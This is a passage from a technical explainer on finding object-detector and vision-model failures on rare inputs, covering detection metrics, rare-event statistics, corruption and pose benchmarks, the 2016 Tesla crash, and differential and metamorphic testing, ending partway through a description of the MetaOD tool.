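# Testing object detectors and other vision networks: automated discovery of errors on rare inputs

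## Object detectors, test sets and why rare cases go untested

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and they are also used in robotics, surveillance, factory inspection and medical imaging. Developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of images that people have labelled and that were not used in training. A detector can do well on a test set and still fail on rare inputs, which can occur in use but are so infrequent that ordinary test sets contain few or no examples of them. Rare inputs include images of an overturned truck or of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at night.

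*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) cites a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer because the system did not recognise the white vehicle against a bright sky. According to the paper, the company's test set had no such cases, so testing missed them. DeepXplore was an early tool for finding such errors automatically. It worked on image classifiers (networks that give one label to a whole image), steering networks and malware filters. Methods for detectors came later.

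### What a detector returns

Take a street image with three objects in it: a car, a cyclist, and a pedestrian whom the car partly hides. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, write a detector's output as a list of triples, each holding a box, a label and a confidence. For the street image the list might look like this:

| Label | Confidence | What is really inside the box |
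|---|---|---|
| car | 0.94 | the car |
| cyclist | 0.71 | the cyclist |
| pedestrian | 0.41 | a poster of a person |
| pedestrian | 0.22 | the half-hidden pedestrian |

Whoever deploys the detector sets a confidence threshold and discards every box below it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the car and the cyclist, so the pedestrian is missed. Lowering it to 0.2 keeps the pedestrian but also the poster. No threshold works for this image, because the false pedestrian on the poster has a higher score than the real one.

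Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Reducing the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers precision from 2 out of 2 to 3 out of 4 and raises recall from 2 out of 3 to 3 out of 3.

Whether a box counts as correct also depends on its position. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the car is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 50 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 150 × 100 = 15,000 pixels, the total area is 25,000, and the IoU is 0.6. Most evaluations accept a box with the correct label if its IoU with the true box is above 0.5, so this one passes. A box shifted by 100 pixels would have an IoU of 0.33 and fail.

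The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolbox for analysing detector errors, describes how it is computed. For each class, the evaluator matches every real object to at most one box, then pools the boxes from all test images and sorts them from most to least confident. It calculates precision and recall at each point down the list, and the area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class. The mAP is the mean over all classes. COCO, the benchmark of everyday photographs used to compare most detectors, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which makes the score much stricter about box placement.

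Current real-time detectors score between about 40 and 60 on that scale. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of the latest model in the widely deployed YOLO family. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.1 for its largest model, the first real-time detector to score above 60. The same model scores only 43.2 on small objects, and 78.5 overall if an IoU of 0.5 is enough.

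### The basic errors

A detector can fail in three basic ways, which Wang and Su call recognition failures (missing a real object or detecting one that is not there), classification failures (finding an object but giving it the wrong class) and localisation failures (placing the box badly).

Bolya and colleagues divide detection errors more finely, into six types. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class is a classification error. A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. A box in that range with the wrong class has both errors, which counts as a third type. A box with an IoU below 0.1 means the detector has mistaken background for an object. A second box for the same object is a duplicate, and the sixth type is a missed object. Many detectors propose several boxes per object and remove the surplus in a clean-up step, but Jocher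 and colleagues trained YOLO26 to return one box per object without that step.

Missed objects have to be counted separately from other errors because the detector returns no box for them that could be inspected. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), for example, estimates how likely each returned box is to be wrong, so it has to leave missed objects out of that estimate and count them separately. This is awkward when testing a driving system, because an undetected pedestrian is the error that matters most.

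The IoU threshold affects how many errors of each type a detector makes. Bolya and colleagues measured how much each type of error matters by correcting all errors of that type and recording how much the score rose. They used the same boxes from the detector Mask R-CNN at different thresholds. At an IoU of 0.5, correcting every badly placed box added 6.2 points to a score of 61.7. At 0.9, the same correction added 55.1 points to a score of 12.0. A count of failures found therefore means little without the threshold, and the right threshold depends on the job. A robot hand needs an exact box, while a doctor looking for a tumour mainly needs to know that it is there.

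Human labels are not always reliable either. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's most confident errors on COCO and traced 30 of the top 100 localisation errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors to bad labels, such as an unlabelled doughnut in a tray of doughnuts. Some cases had no clear answer, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person.

### Why a random test set misses rare cases

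Suppose some condition, say a pedestrian half hidden at night, occurs in 1 of every 20,000 frames (single images from a camera), and the detector misses the pedestrian in 60% of them. A developer draws 5,000 frames at random for a test set. The chance that none of them shows the condition is

(1 − 1/20,000)^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78.

The test set therefore has a 78% chance of containing no example of the condition, which leaves the developer no way to notice the weakness. The chance that it contains no frame on which the detector fails is higher, about 86%. In a fleet of vehicles that processes a million frames a day, the detector meets the condition about 50 times a day and fails about 30 times.

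A million frames is not many, because a single car can record that many in about three and a half hours. The cars that recorded Waymo's driving dataset, described below, carry eight cameras running at 10 frames a second. Frames from one video are also far from independent. One camera records 50 frames in five seconds, so the day's 50 rare frames could all come from a single encounter. For the same reason, a test set of 5,000 frames cut from a few hundred drives contains fewer distinct situations than 5,000 frames drawn separately.

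To build *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of difficult scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving for construction zones, debris on the road, vehicles cutting in and other challenging situations. Their automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. This figure combines many kinds of scene, so any single kind is rarer. It may be too low, because the rules relied on labels from Waymo's own perception software and could miss scenes that the software misread.

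Even when a test set contains the rare condition, errors on it barely change the overall score. If 10 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians are half hidden at night and the detector misses 6 of those 10, pedestrian recall falls by 0.06 of a percentage point, which may be less than the difference between two ordinary training runs.

Benchmark scores also need careful reading because developers may have fitted recent detectors to the benchmark. Robinson and colleagues argue that this has happened with COCO, partly because developers use the same COCO images to choose between versions of a model and to report its accuracy. They compare two medium-sized detectors, D-FINE and the older RT-DETR. D-FINE leads by six points on COCO (55.0 against 49.0) but by only one on a collection of 100 more varied datasets (60.6 against 59.6). One pair of models is thin evidence, and the researchers have a rival detector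 to promote, but the smaller lead is what one would expect if they are right.

### What zero failures can prove

A test with no failures does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, provided n is larger than about 30. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical trials, warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, and the same question applies to a detector test with poor labels.

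For 5,000 frames without a failure, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A fleet that processes a million frames a day could therefore still have up to 600 failures a day. In the example above, the true failure rate was 0.003% (60% of 1 in 20,000), and a developer would need 100,000 independent frames without a failure to establish a bound that low. The frames must also come from the conditions in which the detector will be used, because a test without failures in California says little about performance in snow.

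Measuring a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 0.003% with a standard error of a tenth of that value, a tester needs about 100 observed failures, which means labelling some 3.3 million random frames. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) names this problem and explains that when the events of interest are rare, most of the available data contain little information about them, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) still treats it as a major obstacle, and adds that rare cases are hard to pick out of a large collection without either missing many or raising many false alarms.

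### The testing loop

The alternative to labelling millions of random frames is to go looking for failures. The methods differ a great deal in their details but share one loop, run on the system under test (the model or system whose errors the tester wants to find):

1. Obtain an input. It may be a stored photograph, a changed version of one, a picture from a generative model or a scene from a simulator.
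2. Run the model on it.
3. Judge the output.
4. Keep the input if the output is wrong.
5. Use the results so far to choose the next input.

Step 5 separates a search from random testing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that random search becomes inefficient or hopeless when failures are rare, so most methods use a cost function, a number that shows how close a test came to failure. For a detector, the confidence of the correct box can serve as this number. If darkening the street image lowers the cyclist's score from 0.71 to 0.63, the detector has not failed yet, but the drop shows that darkening brings it closer to failure. A pass-or-fail record would be the same for both images.

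Two difficulties recur in every version of the loop. The first, which Pei and colleagues described in 2017, is that a program can produce thousands of new images an hour, but nobody has labelled them. Software engineers call a means of deciding whether an output is right a test oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. Some methods get around it by comparing several models on the same image (differential testing). Others check that a known change to the image has the expected effect on the output (a metamorphic relation). A simulator can also supply a record of what it placed in the scene.

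The second difficulty is making sure that the altered images are valid tests. A search that can darken an image without limit will end with a black rectangle, and a detector that finds no cyclist there has not made an error, because a person couldn't see one either. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, since an image can look strange but still be recognisable, or look normal but no longer match its original label. Wang and Su, who paste extra objects into photographs, took care to avoid implausible scenes such as a car on a table, and they did not count it as an error if the detector missed the pasted object itself.

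*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), which covers classifiers, lists test adequacy as a third issue alongside inputs and oracles. Test adequacy is the question of how to tell when one has tested enough. The 3/n rule can't answer it for a guided search, because the rule assumes random sampling.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

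For the same reason, the share of tests that fail during a search is not the system's failure rate in use. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. Falsification searches for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the failure most likely to occur in practice. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail under real conditions. Falsification is useful to a developer who wants to uncover unknown weaknesses, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs an estimate of its failure probability.

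In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator generated the images, and the search varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. A failure was a missed runway. After each round, the method updated a statistical model that predicts where the detector fails and takes little compute to run. The method then chose three new tests: one where the model's prediction was least certain, one at the edge of a predicted failure region and one inside such a region.

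The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, or 57.2%. The estimated probability of failure on a real approach was 0.58%, so random sampling would find about 6 failures on average in as many tests.

The step from the first number to the second rests on importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in use, q(x) the probability that the search picks it, and f(x) equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then the failure probability is approximately

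(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the search visits some situation a thousand times as often as a real aircraft would, each failure there counts for a thousandth. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues applied this weighting to their statistical model's predictions over a fine grid of angles and distances, instead of running the simulator hundreds of thousands more times.

A search that is good at finding failures can be poor at estimating their rate. Moss and colleagues ran several versions of their method for 90 tests each on an artificial problem with a known answer. The version that only sampled predicted failure regions found the most failures, in 71% of its tests, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 22%. The version that only explored uncertain areas found failures in 4% of its tests, and its estimate was off by 4%. The version that combined all three of the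 method's kinds of test found failures in 30% of its tests and had the smallest error, 3.6%.

No such check was possible for the runway detector, because nobody knows its true failure rate. The estimate also depends heavily on p(x). The researchers assumed that descent angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree. They stress that a different assumption would give a different failure probability, and that recorded flights would be a better basis for p(x). They had to model only two quantities, whereas a street scene has hundreds, and for most of those no one has measured how often each value occurs.

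## The kinds of rare input that expose failures

Street scenes can vary in many ways, so it helps to sort rare inputs by what is unusual about them. Each kind causes errors for different reasons and needs a different type of test.

| What is unusual | Example on the road |
|---|---|
| The image signal | Fog, glare, motion blur or dirt on the lens |
| The object's appearance or pose | An overturned truck |
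| Its surroundings or companions | A pedestrian on a motorway |
| Occlusion or size | A child between parked cars, a cyclist far ahead |
| The class itself | A loose tyre, if nobody labelled tyres in the training images |
| A combination of common conditions | A cyclist in the rain at dusk |

One image can belong to several rows. The failures in every row have the same underlying cause. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the training images, but it does not determine what the network will output for images unlike them.

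Researchers ran many of the basic experiments on these kinds of input between 2018 and 2022. Their numbers describe the detectors of those years, not newer ones such as YOLO26 or RF-DETR, but the reasons they found for failure are still useful to testers.

### The image signal

Fog, blur and sensor noise change an image's pixels but leave the objects in place. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) measured how such changes affect detectors. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to test images from COCO, PASCAL VOC (an older, similar collection) and Cityscapes (a collection of street scenes). The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each was applied at five strengths. Developers are not allowed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to show how a detector performs under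 unforeseen disturbances.

If P(c,s) is a detector's accuracy under corruption c at strength s, the share of its performance that it keeps is

[(1/75) Σ P(c,s)] / P(clean),

where the sum runs over all 75 pairs of corruption and strength. For Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, the results were:

| Test images | Clean score | Mean corrupted score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
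| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The fair comparison is between COCO and Cityscapes, because their scores average over stricter IoU thresholds, while the PASCAL score requires only an IoU of 0.5. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

The detector coped fairly well with fog and added brightness, which alter almost the whole image but leave local structure intact. Impulse noise did far more harm, although it alters only a few pixels. This may be because the network relied on fine texture, which noise destroys. In a training experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers added a copy of every training image repainted in the style of a random painting, which replaces the texture and keeps the shapes. The score on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, and the score on clean images barely changed.

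Artificial corruptions are useful only if they predict the effects of real weather, and there is less evidence that they do. A detector trained on clear-weather driving images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The small effect of rain means little, because many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. Darkness had a larger effect, lowering the score of a detector trained on daytime images from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. Dense simulated fog cut the Cityscapes score from 36.4 to 18.7. Training on the repainted images helped in all of these conditions, which suggests some link between artificial and natural disturbances. The benchmark has no corruption that imitates glare from a low sun. Its closest match to a dirty lens is spatter, one of four extra corruptions set aside for tuning.

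Detectors kept more of their performance on COCO, up to 57%, when the part of the network that extracts image features was larger. This gives some reason to expect newer detectors to do better, but the result doesn't measure them directly.

### Appearance and pose

A network may not recognise a truck on its side, even though the truck has the same parts and colours as an upright one. People nearly always photograph trucks upright, so the network has learned what trucks look like mostly from upright views.

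*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on objects in unusual poses. The test images showed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, each rendered against a plain background. On ordinary views the classifier was right 83% of the time. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, it was right on 3.09% of the images for the median object. Turning an object by about 10 degrees was sometimes enough to change a correct answer into a wrong one.

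These classifier results partly carry over to a detector. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

The 3% is a share of all possible poses, and most of those, such as a bus upside down in the air, never occur on a road. Many random poses also put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers were concentrated among the closer ones. But some of the misclassified poses do occur. Alcorn and colleagues found photographs on the internet of real vehicles in poses that the classifier got wrong, and reproduced the errors with their 3D models.

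The classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, as we would expect if unfamiliar views were the problem. Training on odd poses of the 30 objects did little to help with other objects of the same classes. A developer who adds the failures from a test to the training set may therefore fix those failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

### The Tesla crash of 2016

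On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it. The driver died. The car was travelling at 74 miles per hour on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. Pei and colleagues cite this crash and blame the bright sky, which would make it a failure of the image signal.

That explanation comes from Tesla's own statement, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect*. The official investigations neither confirm it nor rule it out. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none showed the crash, so they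 could not check what the camera had captured at that moment. A witness driving behind the truck told them that sun glare was not a problem. The car was also heading east in the late afternoon, with the sun behind it, although a white trailer can still be hard to pick out against a bright sky.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2017), describes a more basic limitation. The camera system recognised vehicles using a large dataset of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. Automatic braking also required the camera and the radar to agree, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the dozen carmakers the regulator surveyed had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

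The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It found that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car's driver, who relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

The official findings suggest the crash had more to do with viewpoint and intended use than with brightness. Trucks seen from the side are common on the road, but they were missing from the data the camera system relied on. A tester who brightened the sky in pictures of trucks seen from behind would not have found this gap. Nearly three years later, in March 2019, another Tesla on partial automation struck the side of a semitrailer and lost its roof as it passed underneath, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between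 Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

### Surroundings and companions

A detector's decision about an object also depends on the pixels around it. This usually helps, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a sofa. But it can cause errors when the surroundings are unusual.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into others. In the best-known example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labeled the elephant a chair. The detector's output for other objects changed too. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

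To see how common such effects were, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes for the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below 0.5. By that measure, 20.6% of positions were affected, or 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. The measure misses some errors, because one lost object in a crowded picture lowers the average only a little.

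Another of their tests shows how this can happen. In one image, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and the label depended on pixels that were not part of the cat. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label, but blacking out the background inside the box as well changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of context. Pasting leaves sharp edges that rarely occur in real photographs, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, and these edges may confuse a detector whatever the scene. Errors also appeared when the researchers copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which introduced no unfamiliar kinds of object. In one of those pictures, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. Unfamiliar combinations of objects are therefore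 not the only cause of the errors, and 29 images are too few to show how much they contribute. Wang and Su later turned object insertion into an automated test for detectors.

### Occlusion and size

Most of the changes in the elephant experiment came from the elephant covering other objects, as the drop from 20.6% to 4.5% shows. When up to a fifth of an object's box was covered, the figure was only 6.7%. The 20.6% figure overstates the problem, because a detector that stops reporting a cup entirely hidden behind an elephant has made no mistake.

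Partly covering an object causes errors in two ways. It hides some of the parts the network uses to recognise the object, and it mixes in features of whatever is in front. When Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted a keyboard over part of a hot dog, the detector returned a sandwich and a doughnut. Crowds pose a further risk for detectors that remove surplus boxes in a clean-up step. If two pedestrians overlap heavily, that step can delete the box around the one behind as a duplicate.

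Small objects are difficult because they contain little information. Many detectors work internally on grids 8 to 32 times coarser than the image, so a pedestrian 16 pixels wide is at most two cells wide on the grid. Current models still struggle with small objects, and RF-DETR scores much lower on them. But part of the difference comes from the scoring. If a box 100 pixels wide is 3 pixels too far to the right, its IoU with the true box is 97/103, or 0.94. For a box 10 pixels wide, the same 3 pixels reduce the IoU to 7/13, or 0.54, which fails nearly all of COCO's thresholds.

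### Classes never trained on

Most detectors have a fixed list of classes. Any object in the training images that is not on the list counts as background, so training teaches the network to ignore it. A detector trained on images containing thousands of unlabelled traffic cones may be worse at detecting cones as objects than one trained on images with none.

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a test set from three driving datasets. It has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and barriers. Each object had to block the car's path or be about to, and it had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one. More than 90% of the objects belong to uncommon classes.

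The largest source had a million scenes, too many for people to inspect. The researchers therefore used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to find solid objects near the car. They discarded objects that were part of the background, then those that an existing detector had found. About 10% of the scenes remained. People inspected these and kept 1,057, or roughly 0.1% of the million.

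The main measure was recall, averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. A box counted if it fitted the object, whatever label the detector gave it. The best detector, a RetinaNet trained on ordinary driving images, reached 40.4% on its own validation images but 12.8% on CODA. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 23.2% of the CODA objects. An "open-world" detector, designed to report unknown objects as unknown, reached only 8.3%.

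These figures partly overstate the problem, because removing everything that a detector had already found is bound to leave a set that detectors do badly on. The effect seems modest, though, since RetinaNet's recall was 10.2% on the filtered scenes and 12.8% on the whole set, which also includes scenes that people picked without the filter. A more serious qualification is that most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar items, which are missing from the usual label lists but not rare on roads. A developer could add them to the list, and Li and colleagues found that the detectors trained with the longest list did best on the uncommon classes.

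No list of classes can be complete, however. Open-vocabulary detectors accept class names as text, so they don't need retraining for every new class, but someone still has to think of the name. The RetinaNet also did worse on unusual examples of classes it knew, which a longer list would not have fixed. It found 27.5% of the unusual cars, cyclists and pedestrians in CODA.

### Combinations of common conditions

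Suppose 5% of a fleet's frames show dusk, 10% show rain and 2% show a cyclist. If the three are independent, all three appear together in 1 frame in 10,000, so a training set can have many examples of each condition but almost none of the combination. With 20 conditions there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so collecting examples of every combination soon becomes impractical.

Several mild effects can add up to a failure. In the street image described earlier, the detector gave the cyclist a confidence of 0.71, above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose that dusk alone lowers the score to 0.63 and rain alone lowers it to 0.57, so the detector still finds the cyclist in either condition. If the two drops add together, the score with both is 0.49, and the detector misses the cyclist. A test that changes one condition at a time would not find this failure.

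Researchers have measured the effects of combined conditions less often than those of single conditions. Michaelis and colleagues applied their corruptions one at a time. Alcorn and colleagues combined random poses with bright, medium and dark lighting, and for the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between the three lighting levels. But accuracy was already close to 3%, so it had almost no room to fall, and the experiment gives little evidence about the combined effect of a slightly unusual pose and slightly poor light.

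Special collections of rare scenes also contain few combinations of rare conditions. Night scenes make up 9% of CODA's 1,500 images and rainy scenes 4%. If the two were independent, only about five images would show a rainy night. Simulators are attractive because they can render such a scene on demand.

### Errors of general vision-language models

The newest evidence on basic errors of perception comes from vision-language models rather than object detectors. These models take images and text and answer in words.

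In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include an image. One question is how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that these five would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 86% of the time on average.

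These models' errors cluster on particular questions, which they get wrong repeatedly. A model that is right 97% of the time therefore gives 16 correct answers in a row more often than the 61% expected if errors occurred at random. This clustering helps testers because they can find and study a failure that recurs.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second one found almost the same share of perception errors. More reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. On the strict measure, raising the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose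 only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The exam cannot measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

Other benchmarks from 2026 also point to perception as a source of failures, although none specifically tests rare inputs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception errors. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, seems to be the hardest of these benchmarks for models. The best of six models solved 9 of its 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1%.

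Different models often fail on the same things. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of the 2,876 items in all three runs. On tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Differential testing finds errors by comparing models, so it cannot reveal an error that all of them make in the same way.

### Natural and adversarial rarity

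An attacker designs an adversarial input to make a network fail, whereas all the inputs described so far could arise without anyone intending harm. In the classic form, the attacker changes every pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a completely different answer.

A simplified calculation shows why such images almost never arise by chance. Suppose a detector's score for an object depends on the image's d pixel values through a weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and that all the weights have about the same size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε moves every one in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is

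ε Σ|wᵢ| ≈ εwd.

Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε raises some terms of the weighted sum and lowers others. Most of these changes cancel, so the sum typically shifts by only εw√d. The designed change, at the same strength, shifts it √d times as much. For a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, which has about 1.2 million values, that is about 1,100 times as much. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the approximation is reasonable for very small changes.

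A method that finds adversarial images shows that the network has a weakness, but not that a camera will ever record an image that triggers it. In the failure-probability formula, p(x) is practically zero for such images. A detector may also withstand every tiny change to a picture of an upright truck and still miss an overturned truck, because overturning the truck changes the image far more. Adversarial inputs matter where someone has a motive to attack, which is a question of security more than of rare events.

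The two problems partly overlap. Michaelis and colleagues note that in earlier work on image classifiers, a defence against adversarial images also improved results on corrupted ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the pose experiment by Alcorn and colleagues on the border between the two, because the search works against the network as an attacker would but changes only an object's position and rotation, and can change them a great deal. Six numbers describe a pose, and the network gets most poses wrong, so random sampling was enough to find errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found errors without optimisation, by pasting an object into an image at a series of positions.

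A tester who has found a failure by optimisation can check whether it is likely to occur in practice by shifting the object slightly, turning it a few degrees or changing the light. If the detector still fails on most of these variants, ordinary traffic could plausibly produce the error. A failure that disappears at the first small change probably depends on a coincidence that a camera is unlikely to capture.

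## Deciding that an output is wrong without a human label

Without labels, testers can compare the outputs of several models (differential testing) or check whether one model responds as expected to a known change in the input (a metamorphic relation). Both methods detect errors only through contradictions between outputs, so they miss any error that doesn't cause one.

### Comparing several models

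DeepXplore uses differential testing to search for images on which several models disagree. With classifiers the comparison is simple, because each model returns one label. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a graded version that calculates the entropy of the models' predictions, which is zero if they all agree and rises as the predictions become more varied. If three of five models predict "truck" and two predict "bus", the entropy is 0.97 bits, and the image is more likely to be worth inspecting than one on which all five agree.

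Detectors are harder to compare. Wang and Su point out that two detectors often report different numbers of objects in the same image, so the tester has to match up the boxes first. Even after matching, if one detector reports a cyclist where the other reports nothing, the tester doesn't know which detector is wrong.

A more serious problem is that models can share errors. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compares pairs of detectors on labelled images and sorts the real objects into those that both found, those that only one found and those that neither found. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, they share about 10, and comparing the detectors exposes about 90 misses for each. If they share 60, the comparison exposes only 40 for each.

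Models trained on similar photographs are likely to make the same errors on rare inputs, because their training data lacks the same unusual views. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that comparing networks' outputs missed errors on some unusual inputs because all the networks gave similar labels. The comparison also flagged several correct outputs as errors. The paper adds that many tasks have few accurate models to compare, and that the same experts may have built them and made the same mistakes.

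### Rules for changed images

A metamorphic relation needs only one model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, illustrate the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester who does not know the sine of some number x can still check that the program's answers for x and −x add up to zero. In general, the relation has the form

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where f is the program, T is the change to the input and T′ is the change that the output should undergo. For a detector, brightening a photograph should leave the boxes where they were, and mirroring it should mirror them.

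*MarMot* (2023), which uses such relations to monitor driving systems, points out that a model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out which errors the check misses. An error passes if making it and then applying T′ gives the same result as applying T′ and then making the error.

Suppose a detector places every box 10 pixels too far to the right in an image W pixels wide, so an object centred at x gets a box centred at x + 10.

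| Change to the image | Position the relation predicts | Position the detector returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten it | x + 10 | x + 10 | 0 |
| Move everything 30 pixels right | x + 40 | x + 40 | 0 |
| Mirror it | W − x − 10 | W − x + 10 | 20 |
| Enlarge it to twice the size | 2x + 20 | 2x + 10 | 10 |

Only mirroring and enlarging reveal the error, and the tester may still miss it if the tolerance is loose. A 20-pixel difference gives an IoU of 0.82 for a box 200 pixels wide, but only 0.33 for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. The calculation assumes that the detector makes the same error on both images.

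Khanbayov and Kurban tested the theory on a vision-language model that answered questions about charts. Of its 900 answers, 97 were wrong but stayed largely the same when the researchers redrew the charts in other styles, so a check for stability cannot catch them. The researchers then changed the data behind the charts, for instance by multiplying a series of values by a constant, which should multiply the answer by the same constant. These checks caught 53.6% of the 97 errors but also flagged 14% of the correct answers.

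Some changes exposed far more errors than others. Multiplying the values exposed 57 of the 64 errors the researchers tried it on, but swapping two labels exposed only 2 of 31. A model that always confuses label A with label B passes the swap test because it confuses them in the same way before and after the swap.

Missed objects are the hardest detector errors to identify without labels. A detector that misses an overturned truck in the original image and in every changed version satisfies any relation based on its own output. A tester can avoid this problem by adding an object at a known position and requiring the detector to find it. *MultiTest* (2024) does this for systems that combine a camera with lidar.

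### MetaOD: inserting an object

Wang and Su's tool, MetaOD, also inserts objects, but it checks what happens to the objects that were already there. It works as follows:

1. A segmentation network, which marks the exact pixels of each object, cuts objects out of photographs. From 1,000 COCO images it extracted 5,843 objects in 79 classes. MetaOD discards the smallest 90% in each class, because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete.
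2. MetaOD chooses an object that fits the background. For a photograph of birds, it picks the bird whose coarse pixel pattern is closest to the average of the birds already there, and resizes it to their average size.
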